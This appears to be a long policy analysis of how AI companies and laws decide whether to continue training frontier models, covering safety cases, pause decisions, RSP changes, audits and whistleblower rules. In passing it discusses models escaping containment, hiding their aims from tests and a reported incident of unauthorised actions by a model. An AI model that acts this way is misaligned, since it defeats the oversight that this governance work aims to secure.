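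- If the model misbehaves anyway, it can't get out. Testers have repeatedly attacked both the isolated environment and the infrastructure around it, and engineers have closed the gaps they found.
- If it tries to get out, staff will find out in time. The monitors catch a high proportion of known kinds of misbehaviour, each serious alert has a deadline, and nobody can alter the logs afterwards.

A reviewer can now object to a particular step. The last claim, for instance, depends on known kinds of misbehaviour, so a reviewer might ask what happens if the model misbehaves in a new way.

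The larger change is in the burden of proof. With capability thresholds, a company can usually continue until its tests show that a model is dangerous, so inconclusive tests don't stop the run unless the company has promised to act on uncertainty. With safety cases, the company has to wait until it can show that the run is safe enough, so inconclusive tests count against continuing. METR's inability to set an upper limit for Mythos 5 would not prove that the model had crossed a threshold, but a safety case that depended on the model being too weak to do harm would lack evidence it needed.

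OpenAI accepted this burden in principle with its September guidelines. An outside authority could impose it too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future regulation.

A safety case doesn't supply a pass mark, though. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which is structured much like a safety case, argues from four weaker claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the company's models. The company finds such misalignment "unlikely" given either its experience with earlier models or its alignment tests, and only "somewhat unlikely" given either its experiments with deliberately bad training or the way it trained these particular models. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but several of these might fail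 together if a model had learned to hide its aims from every test.

The wording also leaves it unclear how much risk Anthropic is accepting. "Very unlikely" could mean one chance in 20 or one in 10,000, and when the risk is a catastrophe, those odds call for very different decisions. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have to approve a Risk Report only in certain cases, so two executives usually decide whether "very unlikely" is good enough.

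Cotra (2026) thinks it is too early to talk of verifying safety cases. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to confirm or disprove, and that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the danger. Cotra wants outside investigators to first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists don't have to trust the investigators' judgement.

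This seems right about the current state of the science. A company that had to write a safety case tomorrow could produce a long document that a willing executive would approve. But the weakness of the evidence is the best reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue development, because otherwise the gaps Cotra describes help them.

### Five reviewers and a limit of 0.5%

Suppose a company will allow three more months of training only if the chance of severe harm is below 0.5%. Five reviewers read the same safety case. Four put the chance at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%, and the fifth puts it at 2% because she has found a weakness in the monitor.

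Each reviewer also gives a range of plausible values, and all five ranges include 0.5%. The most optimistic reviewer can't rule out 0.6%, and the fifth admits that the true figure might be 0.3%.

The company then repairs the monitor in two stages. The fifth reviewer lowers her estimate to 1% after the first repair and to 0.4% after the second. The others keep their estimates, and all five ranges still include 0.5%.

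| Rule | Fifth reviewer at 2% | At 1% | At 0.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the mean | 0.6%: stop | 0.4%: continue | 0.28%: continue |
| Use the median | 0.3%: continue | 0.3%: continue | 0.3%: continue |
| Use the highest estimate | 2%: stop | 1%: stop | 0.4%: continue |
| Stop unless shown safe (every range must lie below 0.5%) | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Continue unless shown dangerous (every range must lie above 0.5%) | Continue | Continue | Continue |

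The last two rows use the same evidence and limit but never give the same result. When uncertainty is this wide, the result depends on the burden of proof and hardly at all on the estimates.

Each of the other rules has a weakness. The median would remain 0.3% even if the fifth reviewer had said 50%, so a serious warning from the only person who found the flaw may have no effect. The mean reflects that warning, but one careless estimate can stop the run. A geometric mean, the fifth root of the five estimates multiplied together, gives extreme values less weight. For the initial estimates it is 0.34%, so even the choice between two kinds of average can decide the outcome.

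If the company uses the highest estimate, every reviewer has a veto. Adding reviewers will then tend to make approval harder, even if the model is no more dangerous. The company could get around the rule by replacing the fifth reviewer with someone more like the first. A numerical limit therefore makes it more important, in one respect, who appoints the reviewers.

The length of the period matters as well. If a six-month run carries a risk of 0.8%, a manager could split it into two three-month runs at about 0.4% each and get both approved. A company that ran at the limit for eight consecutive three-month periods would accept a total risk of about 3.9% over two years. To prevent this, the rule would have to cap total risk over a year or more.

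"Stop unless shown safe" is the most defensible starting point for a decision as serious as continuing a critical-risk run, but the strict form above might never allow a run to continue. A company could soften it by requiring only four of the five ranges to lie below the limit. It would have to choose the rule before seeing the estimates, because otherwise it could pick whichever rule gave the answer it wanted.

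### When rules go out of date

Anthropic's experience supports both sides of the argument about fixed rules. Its 2023 policy required new tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and disclosed this. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly", there would have been no missed deadline to disclose. But Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

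The same policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between the warning level and the dangerous level. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that buffer. Its methods weren't precise enough to predict a buffer with confidence, so staff used observations and rough predictions instead.

A rule's wording can also be unclear. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take this to mean either that AI capabilities would improve twice as fast or that researchers would be twice as productive. Doubling researchers' productivity may not double the rate of improvement, since they may still have to wait for computers. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant capabilities. In May it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

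Both changes may have improved the policy, but they show that a threshold offers limited protection if the company can redefine it while building the models it applies to. Fixed rules at least make changes visible, because outsiders can compare the old text with the new.

Discretion lets a company respond to unforeseen situations, as OpenAI did in August 2026 when it continued some Astra work to test its safeguards. But the company may use the same freedom to avoid a costly stop. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop in version 3 of its policy. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic had already clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. But if a policy only permits a pause, the company can't break it by continuing, and staff who want it to stop have no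 rule to cite.

### Automatic stops and discretionary restarts

Companies can use fixed rules for some parts of the decision and not others. Fixed rules work best when the facts are simple and a mistake would do little harm, which is often true of a short stop. For example, under OpenAI's guidelines a run can pause automatically when nobody has acknowledged an alert, because that is simple to check. OpenAI also gives staff 30 minutes to show that an alarm is false, a rule that is almost as clear.

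It is much harder to write a rule for whether the repairs are good enough, so people have to decide whether to restart the run. They still need some fixed requirements, such as a written explanation of the cause and a repeat of the test that failed. Otherwise a manager could restart the run a few minutes after every automatic stop. The alarms also have to be fairly accurate, because staff who see ten false ones a day will learn to approve restarts without checking the cause.

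A company can also let reviewers be stricter than a fixed rule but not more lenient. For example, it might require a monitor to catch at least 49 of 50 simulated attacks before work restarts. Reviewers could refuse a restart even if the monitor passed, for instance because the attacks were too easy, but they couldn't approve one if it failed. This would protect against lenient reviewers while letting careful ones act on evidence the test missed.

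Rules could also fix when a review must happen but leave its outcome open. OpenAI's leaders proposed something like this for the whole industry in late 2026. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), companies could use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, along with other tests to judge when a model had reached a shared threshold. The first check would focus on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI did not specify the exact threshold or what a company would have to do to pass.

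All of these designs need protection against changes made for a particular model. A company could announce changes to its thresholds in advance and apply them only to models whose training had not yet begun. Anthropic could then have corrected its ambiguous definition without any suspicion that it was changing the threshold for a model it was already testing. If a rule proved too lax, the company could still tighten it at once.

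## Whether competition defeats any internal decision-maker

A chief executive, a board or a safety officer could refuse to let a training run continue. According to the competition argument, none of them will refuse for long, because a company that stops alone loses ground to rivals who may be less careful. Lawfare points out that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going. In 2023 a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on every AI company to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused.

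Under competitive pressure, a safety officer who cared only about the public could reach the same conclusion as a chief executive who cared only about revenue. If so, moving the decision from one internal body to another may change very little.

### Two companies and a pause

Suppose companies A and B are both close to building a dangerous model, and only the first to finish can cause a disaster. The chance of a disaster is 4% if A finishes first and 10% if B does, because B is less careful. A has an 80% chance of finishing first. Pausing would halve the risk from the company that paused, but if A paused alone, its chance of finishing first would fall to 40%.

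If both continue, the total risk is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 10% = 5.2%. If A pauses alone, the total risk rises to 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%, even though A's own model is safer. The first column of the table shows this case, and the other two each change one assumption.

| | Only the first model matters; B's risk is 10% | Only the first model matters; B's risk is 5% | Either model can cause a disaster; B's risk is 10% |
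|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 5.2% | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| A pauses alone | 6.8% | 3.8% | 11.8% |
| Both pause | 2.6% | 2.1% | 6.9% |

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that only the first model matters. Without it, A's pause lowers the total risk however careless B is, as long as the pause doesn't make B more reckless. The assumption fits the main dangers during development poorly, because thieves can steal A's weights, or A's model can break out of its test environment, whether or not B is ahead. It fits better if the worry is that the first company to build an extremely powerful AI will decide what happens to everyone else.

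Even with that assumption, A should pause if B's risk is below 6%, and nobody at A can measure that risk. B's managers may be making the same calculation about A. So it does matter who decides inside the company, because someone with little to gain from continuing is less likely to exaggerate a rival's recklessness.

B might also follow A's example. In the first column, A's pause lowers the expected risk if there is more than about a 38% chance that B will pause too.

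### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

The old commitment already had an exception for competition. As Williams and Freund recount, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly malicious developer heading for an imminent catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version made the exception much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures. In principle, every safeguard therefore depended on what rivals did. Williams and Freund think that many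 readers still took the commitment to pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

Version 3.0 divided the safeguards into two lists. The first contains those Anthropic promised whatever its rivals did, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The second contains more demanding safeguards, which became recommendations for the whole industry. These include security strong enough to stop governments from stealing model weights and, at certain thresholds, a "strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely.

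Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were lax, but it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is similar.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either.
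- Governments had moved slowly and were giving priority to competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, had described security against the most capable governments' top-priority operations as "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a post. According to Williams and Freund, he stressed how much effort the existing protections had taken, agreed that the highest level of security wasn't yet achievable, and thought sufficient regulation looked unlikely. He also acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause. Another reason for the new policy was that the old one gave staff a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it could force a costly pause.

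An executive put the competitive reason more bluntly, telling *Time* magazine that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor).

In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that the company remained free to pause. That doesn't answer Williams and Freund's earlier question of whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even the commitments it had retained.

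### What GovAI's authors made of the change

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively, then became more positive. Their main worry was that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, going ahead without adequate safeguards would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. A pause would also have shown that the company took the danger seriously. They didn't expect the same effect if Anthropic admitted to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then justified proceeding.

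They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding anything in return. They argued that if the problem is that companies can't act alone, as Anthropic claimed, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. They said it could also have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals.

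They based their approval on comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but it believed it would fall behind and lose its ability to do useful safety research. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its decisions. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They also valued the new reports on models used only inside the company.

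An honest weak promise is better than a false one, but the old promise was useful before anyone had to test it. Anthropic wrote that the policy had pushed it to build stronger safeguards, including increasingly accurate filters for dangerous biological and chemical content. A deadline that the company might have missed still gave engineers a reason to hurry. The public goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap are supposed to have the same effect, but Anthropic says they aren't hard commitments.

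### OpenAI's three conditions for lowering safeguards

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework deals with the same problem in a clause on marginal risk. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

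1. It assesses that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause makes most sense for misuse. If a rival's model will help anyone attack a power grid, Astra's refusal to help protects the public less, because attackers can use the rival's model. The case for relaxing containment is much weaker, because a rival's careless release doesn't make it safer for Astra to escape from OpenAI's network. A strict reading of the first condition would therefore let OpenAI relax some refusals but not the isolation of its training machines, though OpenAI didn't spell out that distinction.

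The third condition stops a company from lowering its safeguards to the level of the least careful developer, but if several companies adopted it, each could still go almost that low. The condition gives the public a fixed minimum level of protection only if the least careful developer has one.

Public acknowledgement may be the most useful condition, because it stops OpenAI from quietly using competition as a reason to lower its requirements. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any such change for Astra. But the clause applies only when OpenAI formally lowers its requirements. A chief executive worried about a rival can instead find that the existing safeguards are sufficient, which the clause does not require OpenAI to announce.

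Anthropic uses a different check, which requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) to approve a Risk Report when marginal risk plays a major role. A company could easily adopt both checks, so that it had to get outside directors' consent and make a public statement before relying on the argument from competition.

### The threshold Anthropic crossed before its share sale

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had activated part of its RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Anthropic's own documents describe something much milder than the emergency brake this might suggest.

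In its share prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated research. On 10 November it amended the prospectus to say that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It had not observed such acceleration from its current models. Its 9 November report on Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company called that assessment uncertain.

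The threshold concerns a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with AI itself plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. The policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one, so it doesn't have to wait for lagging indicators, but this also makes the finding hard to check. Anthropic didn't identify the future models it had in mind or say how much acceleration it expected from them. Using figures from the private version of the August Risk Report, METR had calculated that progress was already running at 1.97 times the normal rate, but most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold.

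Crossing the threshold required Anthropic to pursue goals from its roadmap, but not to stop anything. Those goals include recording all critical AI development, using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models, and doing ambitious research on security. The stronger measures at this threshold were recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following them on its own. In the filing, it said it was still evaluating the implications.

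The episode supports one of the arguments for version 3.0. Nine days before the largest share sale on record, Anthropic declared, based on a forecast, that a threshold had been crossed. It might have hesitated if the declaration had required a pause. But the declaration was easier to make because it had so few consequences.

### Critics of Anthropic's race

Also on 18 November, the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open statement led by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better versions of themselves. The statement soon had more than 1,000 signatories, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The signatories, who included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist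 Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze, accused Anthropic of warning that such AI could escape human control, yet racing "to build it first".

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, complained that Anthropic was telling investors its work on self-improvement was a competitive advantage. Mowshowitz had similarly taken the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan was to achieve self-improvement, and that the company claimed it would lose to its rivals otherwise. Directors who believe Anthropic will lose without self-improvement will find it very hard to refuse a training run, because a refusal could look like giving up the business.

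Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wanted Anthropic to stop this work at once and press for laws that would make its competitors stop too. He and Anthropic therefore agree that competitors need binding rules, but disagree about what a company should do before those rules exist.

### What Anthropic paused on 30 November

Twelve days later Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down. News reports differed on what the company had paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote that it was the general release of new advanced models, while Deutscher wrote that it was development of the next one.

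Amodei's own wording about development is narrower. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

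| Activity | Position after 30 November |
|---|---|
| General release of new advanced models | Paused |
| Pretraining of the next model | Delayed until at least January |
| Later-stage training of models that already exist | No halt announced |
| Use of new models to research better ones | Allowed after a 14-day wait |

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported an experiment in which Anthropic staff would have to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research on making future models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement. The wait restricts internal use, which most release rules don't cover, but it is short, and the research can go ahead afterwards.

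In the announcement, Amodei wrote "We recently decided" without specifying whether "we" meant the two executives who normally decide under the RSP, the board or the LTBT. In the passage on the delay, he cited neither the RSP nor the threshold Anthropic had declared crossed three weeks earlier. The company appears to have delayed by choice, not because its rules required it. A different chief executive could have started the run in November under the same policy.

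### Whether the delay was a real sacrifice

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, the delay would use up about half that lead. Deutscher reported that the company also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work. A transfer on that scale, if it happened, would be harder to dismiss as publicity.

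Some readers suspected that the pause set Anthropic back less than it seemed to. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post, writing as Archimedes, wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next weeks on later-stage training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out without seeing how the company used its computers. Another commenter replied that if the pause were a sham, someone inside would probably expose it. That offers some protection, but only if employees knew the original schedule.

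In the same discussion, Roger Dearnaley defended Anthropic's refusal to go further. He argued that if AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when Anthropic leads and perhaps 60% when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. This is the two-company example with larger numbers, and it has the same weakness, because the conclusion depends on the gap between the two estimates, and the people estimating that gap usually admire one company and distrust the others.

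In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions whether staying ahead helps as much as Amodei believes. Amodei thinks a leading company can move its rivals towards better safety practices, for example because they compete for the same recruits. But he accepts that being ahead also accelerates the field, and that a company can still exert some of this influence from behind. Mowshowitz concludes that the influence doesn't justify the acceleration if Anthropic's own standards are inadequate. Amodei's admission also weakens the case against pausing, because a company that falls to second place keeps some of its influence, and the rivals it had been pushing to go faster may slow down a little.

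### Pressure from investors and customers

Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale. Mowshowitz found that when it filed its prospectus, it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before the sale. With that much cash, a six-week delay doesn't threaten the company's survival.

A delay of a year or two might leave Anthropic unable to meet its commitments to buy computing power. The $131 billion and the proceeds of the share sale together cover only a little over a quarter of those commitments, so most of the rest must come from revenue. Amodei may be sincere in saying that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, but each new contract could still make stopping more expensive.

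Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on news of the six-week delay, which gave no sign of investors punishing caution. Investors may have thought that better security protected their money, or that six weeks was too short to matter, but one day's trading is weak evidence.

*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposed a better test: whether the authority to pause a release survives a missed revenue target. Anthropic hasn't faced that test since listing its shares. It slowed down when it had just raised more money than any company had in a public offering. OpenAI, which hasn't had that kind of funding to fall back on, has also paused work, but it restarted its largest run in August within weeks.

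### Companies slow down, but not for long

In June 2026 the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Taken literally, that claim has proved wrong. OpenAI paused some of its training in July, August and September. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, one of which involved unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5. In November Anthropic delayed its next model, though no incident had forced it to.

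The November delay is the best evidence that competition doesn't always override a decision to pause. Most of the earlier pauses are weaker evidence because they came after something had gone wrong. A company whose model has just broken into someone else's computers has legal and commercial reasons to stop for a while, whatever its rivals are doing.

OpenAI's response is encouraging too. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. OpenAI may have slowed down for its own reasons rather than because Anthropic did. But anyone at Anthropic who had argued that OpenAI would certainly race ahead during the delay would have been wrong. Giansiracusa's doubts were largely about other developers, including Elon Musk's companies, and the caution of OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't show that those developers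 would slow down.

All of these pauses were partial or lasted only weeks. None required a company to keep pausing while a rival pulled clearly ahead. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's view that one company's pause would only change who leads. Anthropic thinks a credible slowdown needs several well-resourced developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. It also warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. OpenAI wrote in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

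Both companies were right that a long halt probably needs rules that bind everyone, but that is a poor excuse for skipping a short one. If a monitor needs three weeks of repairs, the delay is short compared with the usual gap between companies, and the repairs reduce the risk of theft or escape no matter which company is ahead. An internal decision-maker can insist on those three weeks. A year-long halt is much more likely to fail, because managers, staff and investors could all plausibly argue that it was making the public less safe.

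A board could make the competition argument harder to abuse by requiring any manager who wants to continue because of a rival to name the rival, estimate its risk and the time a pause would lose, and say what evidence would change the estimate. The board could then compare the forecast with what the rival actually did. It could also publicly offer to extend a pause if named competitors joined, so that management couldn't simply assume they would refuse.

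## How decision-makers are held to account

A board can check a manager's forecast about a rival against what the rival did only if someone wrote the forecast down. The judgement that a critical-risk model is safe enough to keep developing must also be written down if anyone is to check it later. Other people need to know who made that judgement and why, and some of them must be entitled to see the reasons and able to challenge them. Decision-makers must also face consequences for careless or dishonest decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic have more of these arrangements for releases than for development.

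### Naming the decision-maker

Outsiders can identify the two executives who decide at Anthropic. At OpenAI, the decision may fall to an unnamed delegate of the chief executive.

State law doesn't require companies to name the decision-maker either. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, makes the largest AI companies describe their internal governance practices, but they can do so without identifying who approves a training run. The first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), came closer because it would have made companies designate senior staff responsible for compliance. The final version, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires companies to provide only three contacts who can answer officials' enquiries.

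A company could easily improve accountability by recording who holds the delegated power before that person uses it, because after an accident everyone involved has a reason to remember the decision as someone else's.

### Writing down the reasons

OpenAI promises to document the reports that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives, along with SAG's decision and reasoning. It makes no matching promise to record why the chief executive accepted or rejected SAG's advice. Anthropic explains in its Risk Reports why it is continuing development and deployment. Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company did this in a structured way. But a Risk Report can appear long after the decision it explains.

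People judge decisions differently once they know the outcome, so it matters when a decision is reviewed. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told another group that a flood had happened and asked whether the city had been negligent. In the first group, 24% wanted the precaution, while 57% of the second found the city negligent, on otherwise similar evidence. People reviewing a decision to continue training could likewise judge it by whether an accident followed, rather than by whether it was reasonable when it was made.

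A useful record can be short. Suppose a panel restarts a run even though the monitor missed two of 50 simulated attacks. The panel could write that it estimates a 0.3% chance that the model will escape in the next month, that it is relying on the isolated network rather than the monitor, that one member disagreed, and that it will stop the run if any test finds a route to the internet. If the model later escapes by a route that a test had already found, the panel can't plausibly blame bad luck, because it had said it would stop the run in that case.

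The first version of the RAISE Act would have required companies to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, but lawmakers dropped that requirement. Both SB 53 and the final RAISE Act require a company that redacts a document it must publish to keep the full version for five years. Neither law requires a company to record its reasons for resuming a training run.

### Who can see the reasons

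OpenAI's employees can ask for a summary of the evidence and the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have what it calls regular clearance. This lets people who know the systems check the argument themselves, including worrying details that a summary might leave out.

The public may see only part of the companies' reasoning. OpenAI publishes its reasoning for major deployments but may redact or summarise it. Anthropic decides what to remove from its Risk Reports. Version 3.0 of its policy requires an outside review of the redactions only when Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted and the report covers a model able to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that matter for international security. The reviewer then assesses whether the redactions materially change the conclusions.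 The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can also request a review of a report that doesn't meet those conditions.

State officials get some information that the public doesn't. Under SB 53, the largest companies send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. An earlier draft would have made these assessments public, according to a California State Assembly analysis. New York will require similar summaries, but companies will need the state's agreement to use a different schedule.

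The table shows how the duties change as a model moves towards release.

| Rules | During training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Internal records, if SAG reviews the model | Internal records for significant new agents | Public reasons for major deployments |
| Anthropic's policy | Reasons for continuing, in a periodic Risk Report | Risk Report, if the model adds significant risk | Risk Report on every public model |
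| SB 53 | Published practices for securing unreleased weights | Confidential risk summaries | Public summary of risk assessments |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in SB 53, plus a filing with the state | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |

Both laws require a company to describe how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither mentions the decision to continue training. A company might therefore give the state no summary for a model that is still in training and that no one yet uses for other work.

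### How staff can object

Any OpenAI employee can report a possible breach of the Preparedness Framework, or a concern about how the company is applying it, under its Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports and to take corrective action if it substantiates them. The policy dates from October 2024, five months after OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which former employees could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company.

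Anthropic has an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 2.2, from 2025, it also promised a policy that would protect staff from retaliation and let complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer reach the board. Staff need that route because the officer both oversees compliance and helps make the decision they may want to challenge.

Channels for reporting breaches are less helpful when a decision is dangerous but permitted. If OpenAI's chief executive accepts a large residual risk, as the framework allows, an employee who objects may have no breach to report. SB 53, however, protects some employees who disclose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no rule. They must have reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and can report it to the state attorney general,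 a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate.

If such an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. The largest companies must also run an internal process for anonymous reports, give the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

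These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer who notices that the monitor has been off for a week may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law would still protect them if they reported that the company had broken the law. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, and the special protections don't cover disclosures to journalists. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections.

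Outsiders know little about how often staff use any of these channels. From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised information about the employee disclosures the office has reviewed. Complaints that stay inside a company may not appear in the report.

### What an outside auditor can check

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 will bring outside auditors into the six companies that signed it. Stan lists the deadlines they later accepted:

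- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish. President Trump called the voluntary commitments morally binding but told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, Mascellino reported.

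The accord covers development, because its controls must monitor models during training as well as deployment, but the auditor's task is narrow. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". If a company intended its monitor to catch 80% of escape attempts, and it did, the auditor could truthfully confirm that it was operating as intended. The accord doesn't clearly require the auditor to judge whether 80% is enough for a critical-risk model.

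Once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedural commitments. The reviewer can find, for example, that executives sent the board a report late, but it isn't the reviewer's job to decide whether they were right to continue developing the model.

An auditor can learn a lot about a judgement without repeating it. If a company decided to restart training, the auditor could check whether the decision-makers had the full test results, whether they wrote down their reasons before the restart, and whether staff met every condition attached to the decision. The auditor could repeat the most important tests to see whether the evidence was sound. They could also look for patterns across decisions, such as accepting a weak monitor whenever a release is close.

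Estimates that a disaster is unlikely are much harder to check. If a company restarts training 20 times and correctly puts the risk of an escape at 1% each time, it has about an 82% chance of seeing no escapes. If the true risk is 5%, it still has a 36% chance of seeing none. An auditor would need 59 restarts in a row without an escape to rule out a 5% risk with 95% confidence, far more than OpenAI had in the summer of 2026.

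Auditors can check forecasts of common events sooner than forecasts of a model's escape. For example, the people who approve a restart could predict how many simulated attacks the monitor will miss in the next month. Someone who is repeatedly too optimistic about that may also be too optimistic about the chance of an escape. But an audit can't settle how much risk the public should bear for a better model.

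### What the state laws punish

SB 53 and the RAISE Act punish companies for failing to publish a framework, breaking it, concealing incidents or making misleading statements. Neither law forbids a poor development decision in itself, so a company can make a terrible one and still comply if it writes a vague framework, follows it and describes it honestly. The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

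The laws have more force when a company has made a specific promise. If a framework covered by SB 53 requires a halt and the company continues anyway, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even the maximum is trivial for a company of Anthropic's size. In both states only the attorney general can bring these cases, and neither law authorizes the attorney general to stop a training run.

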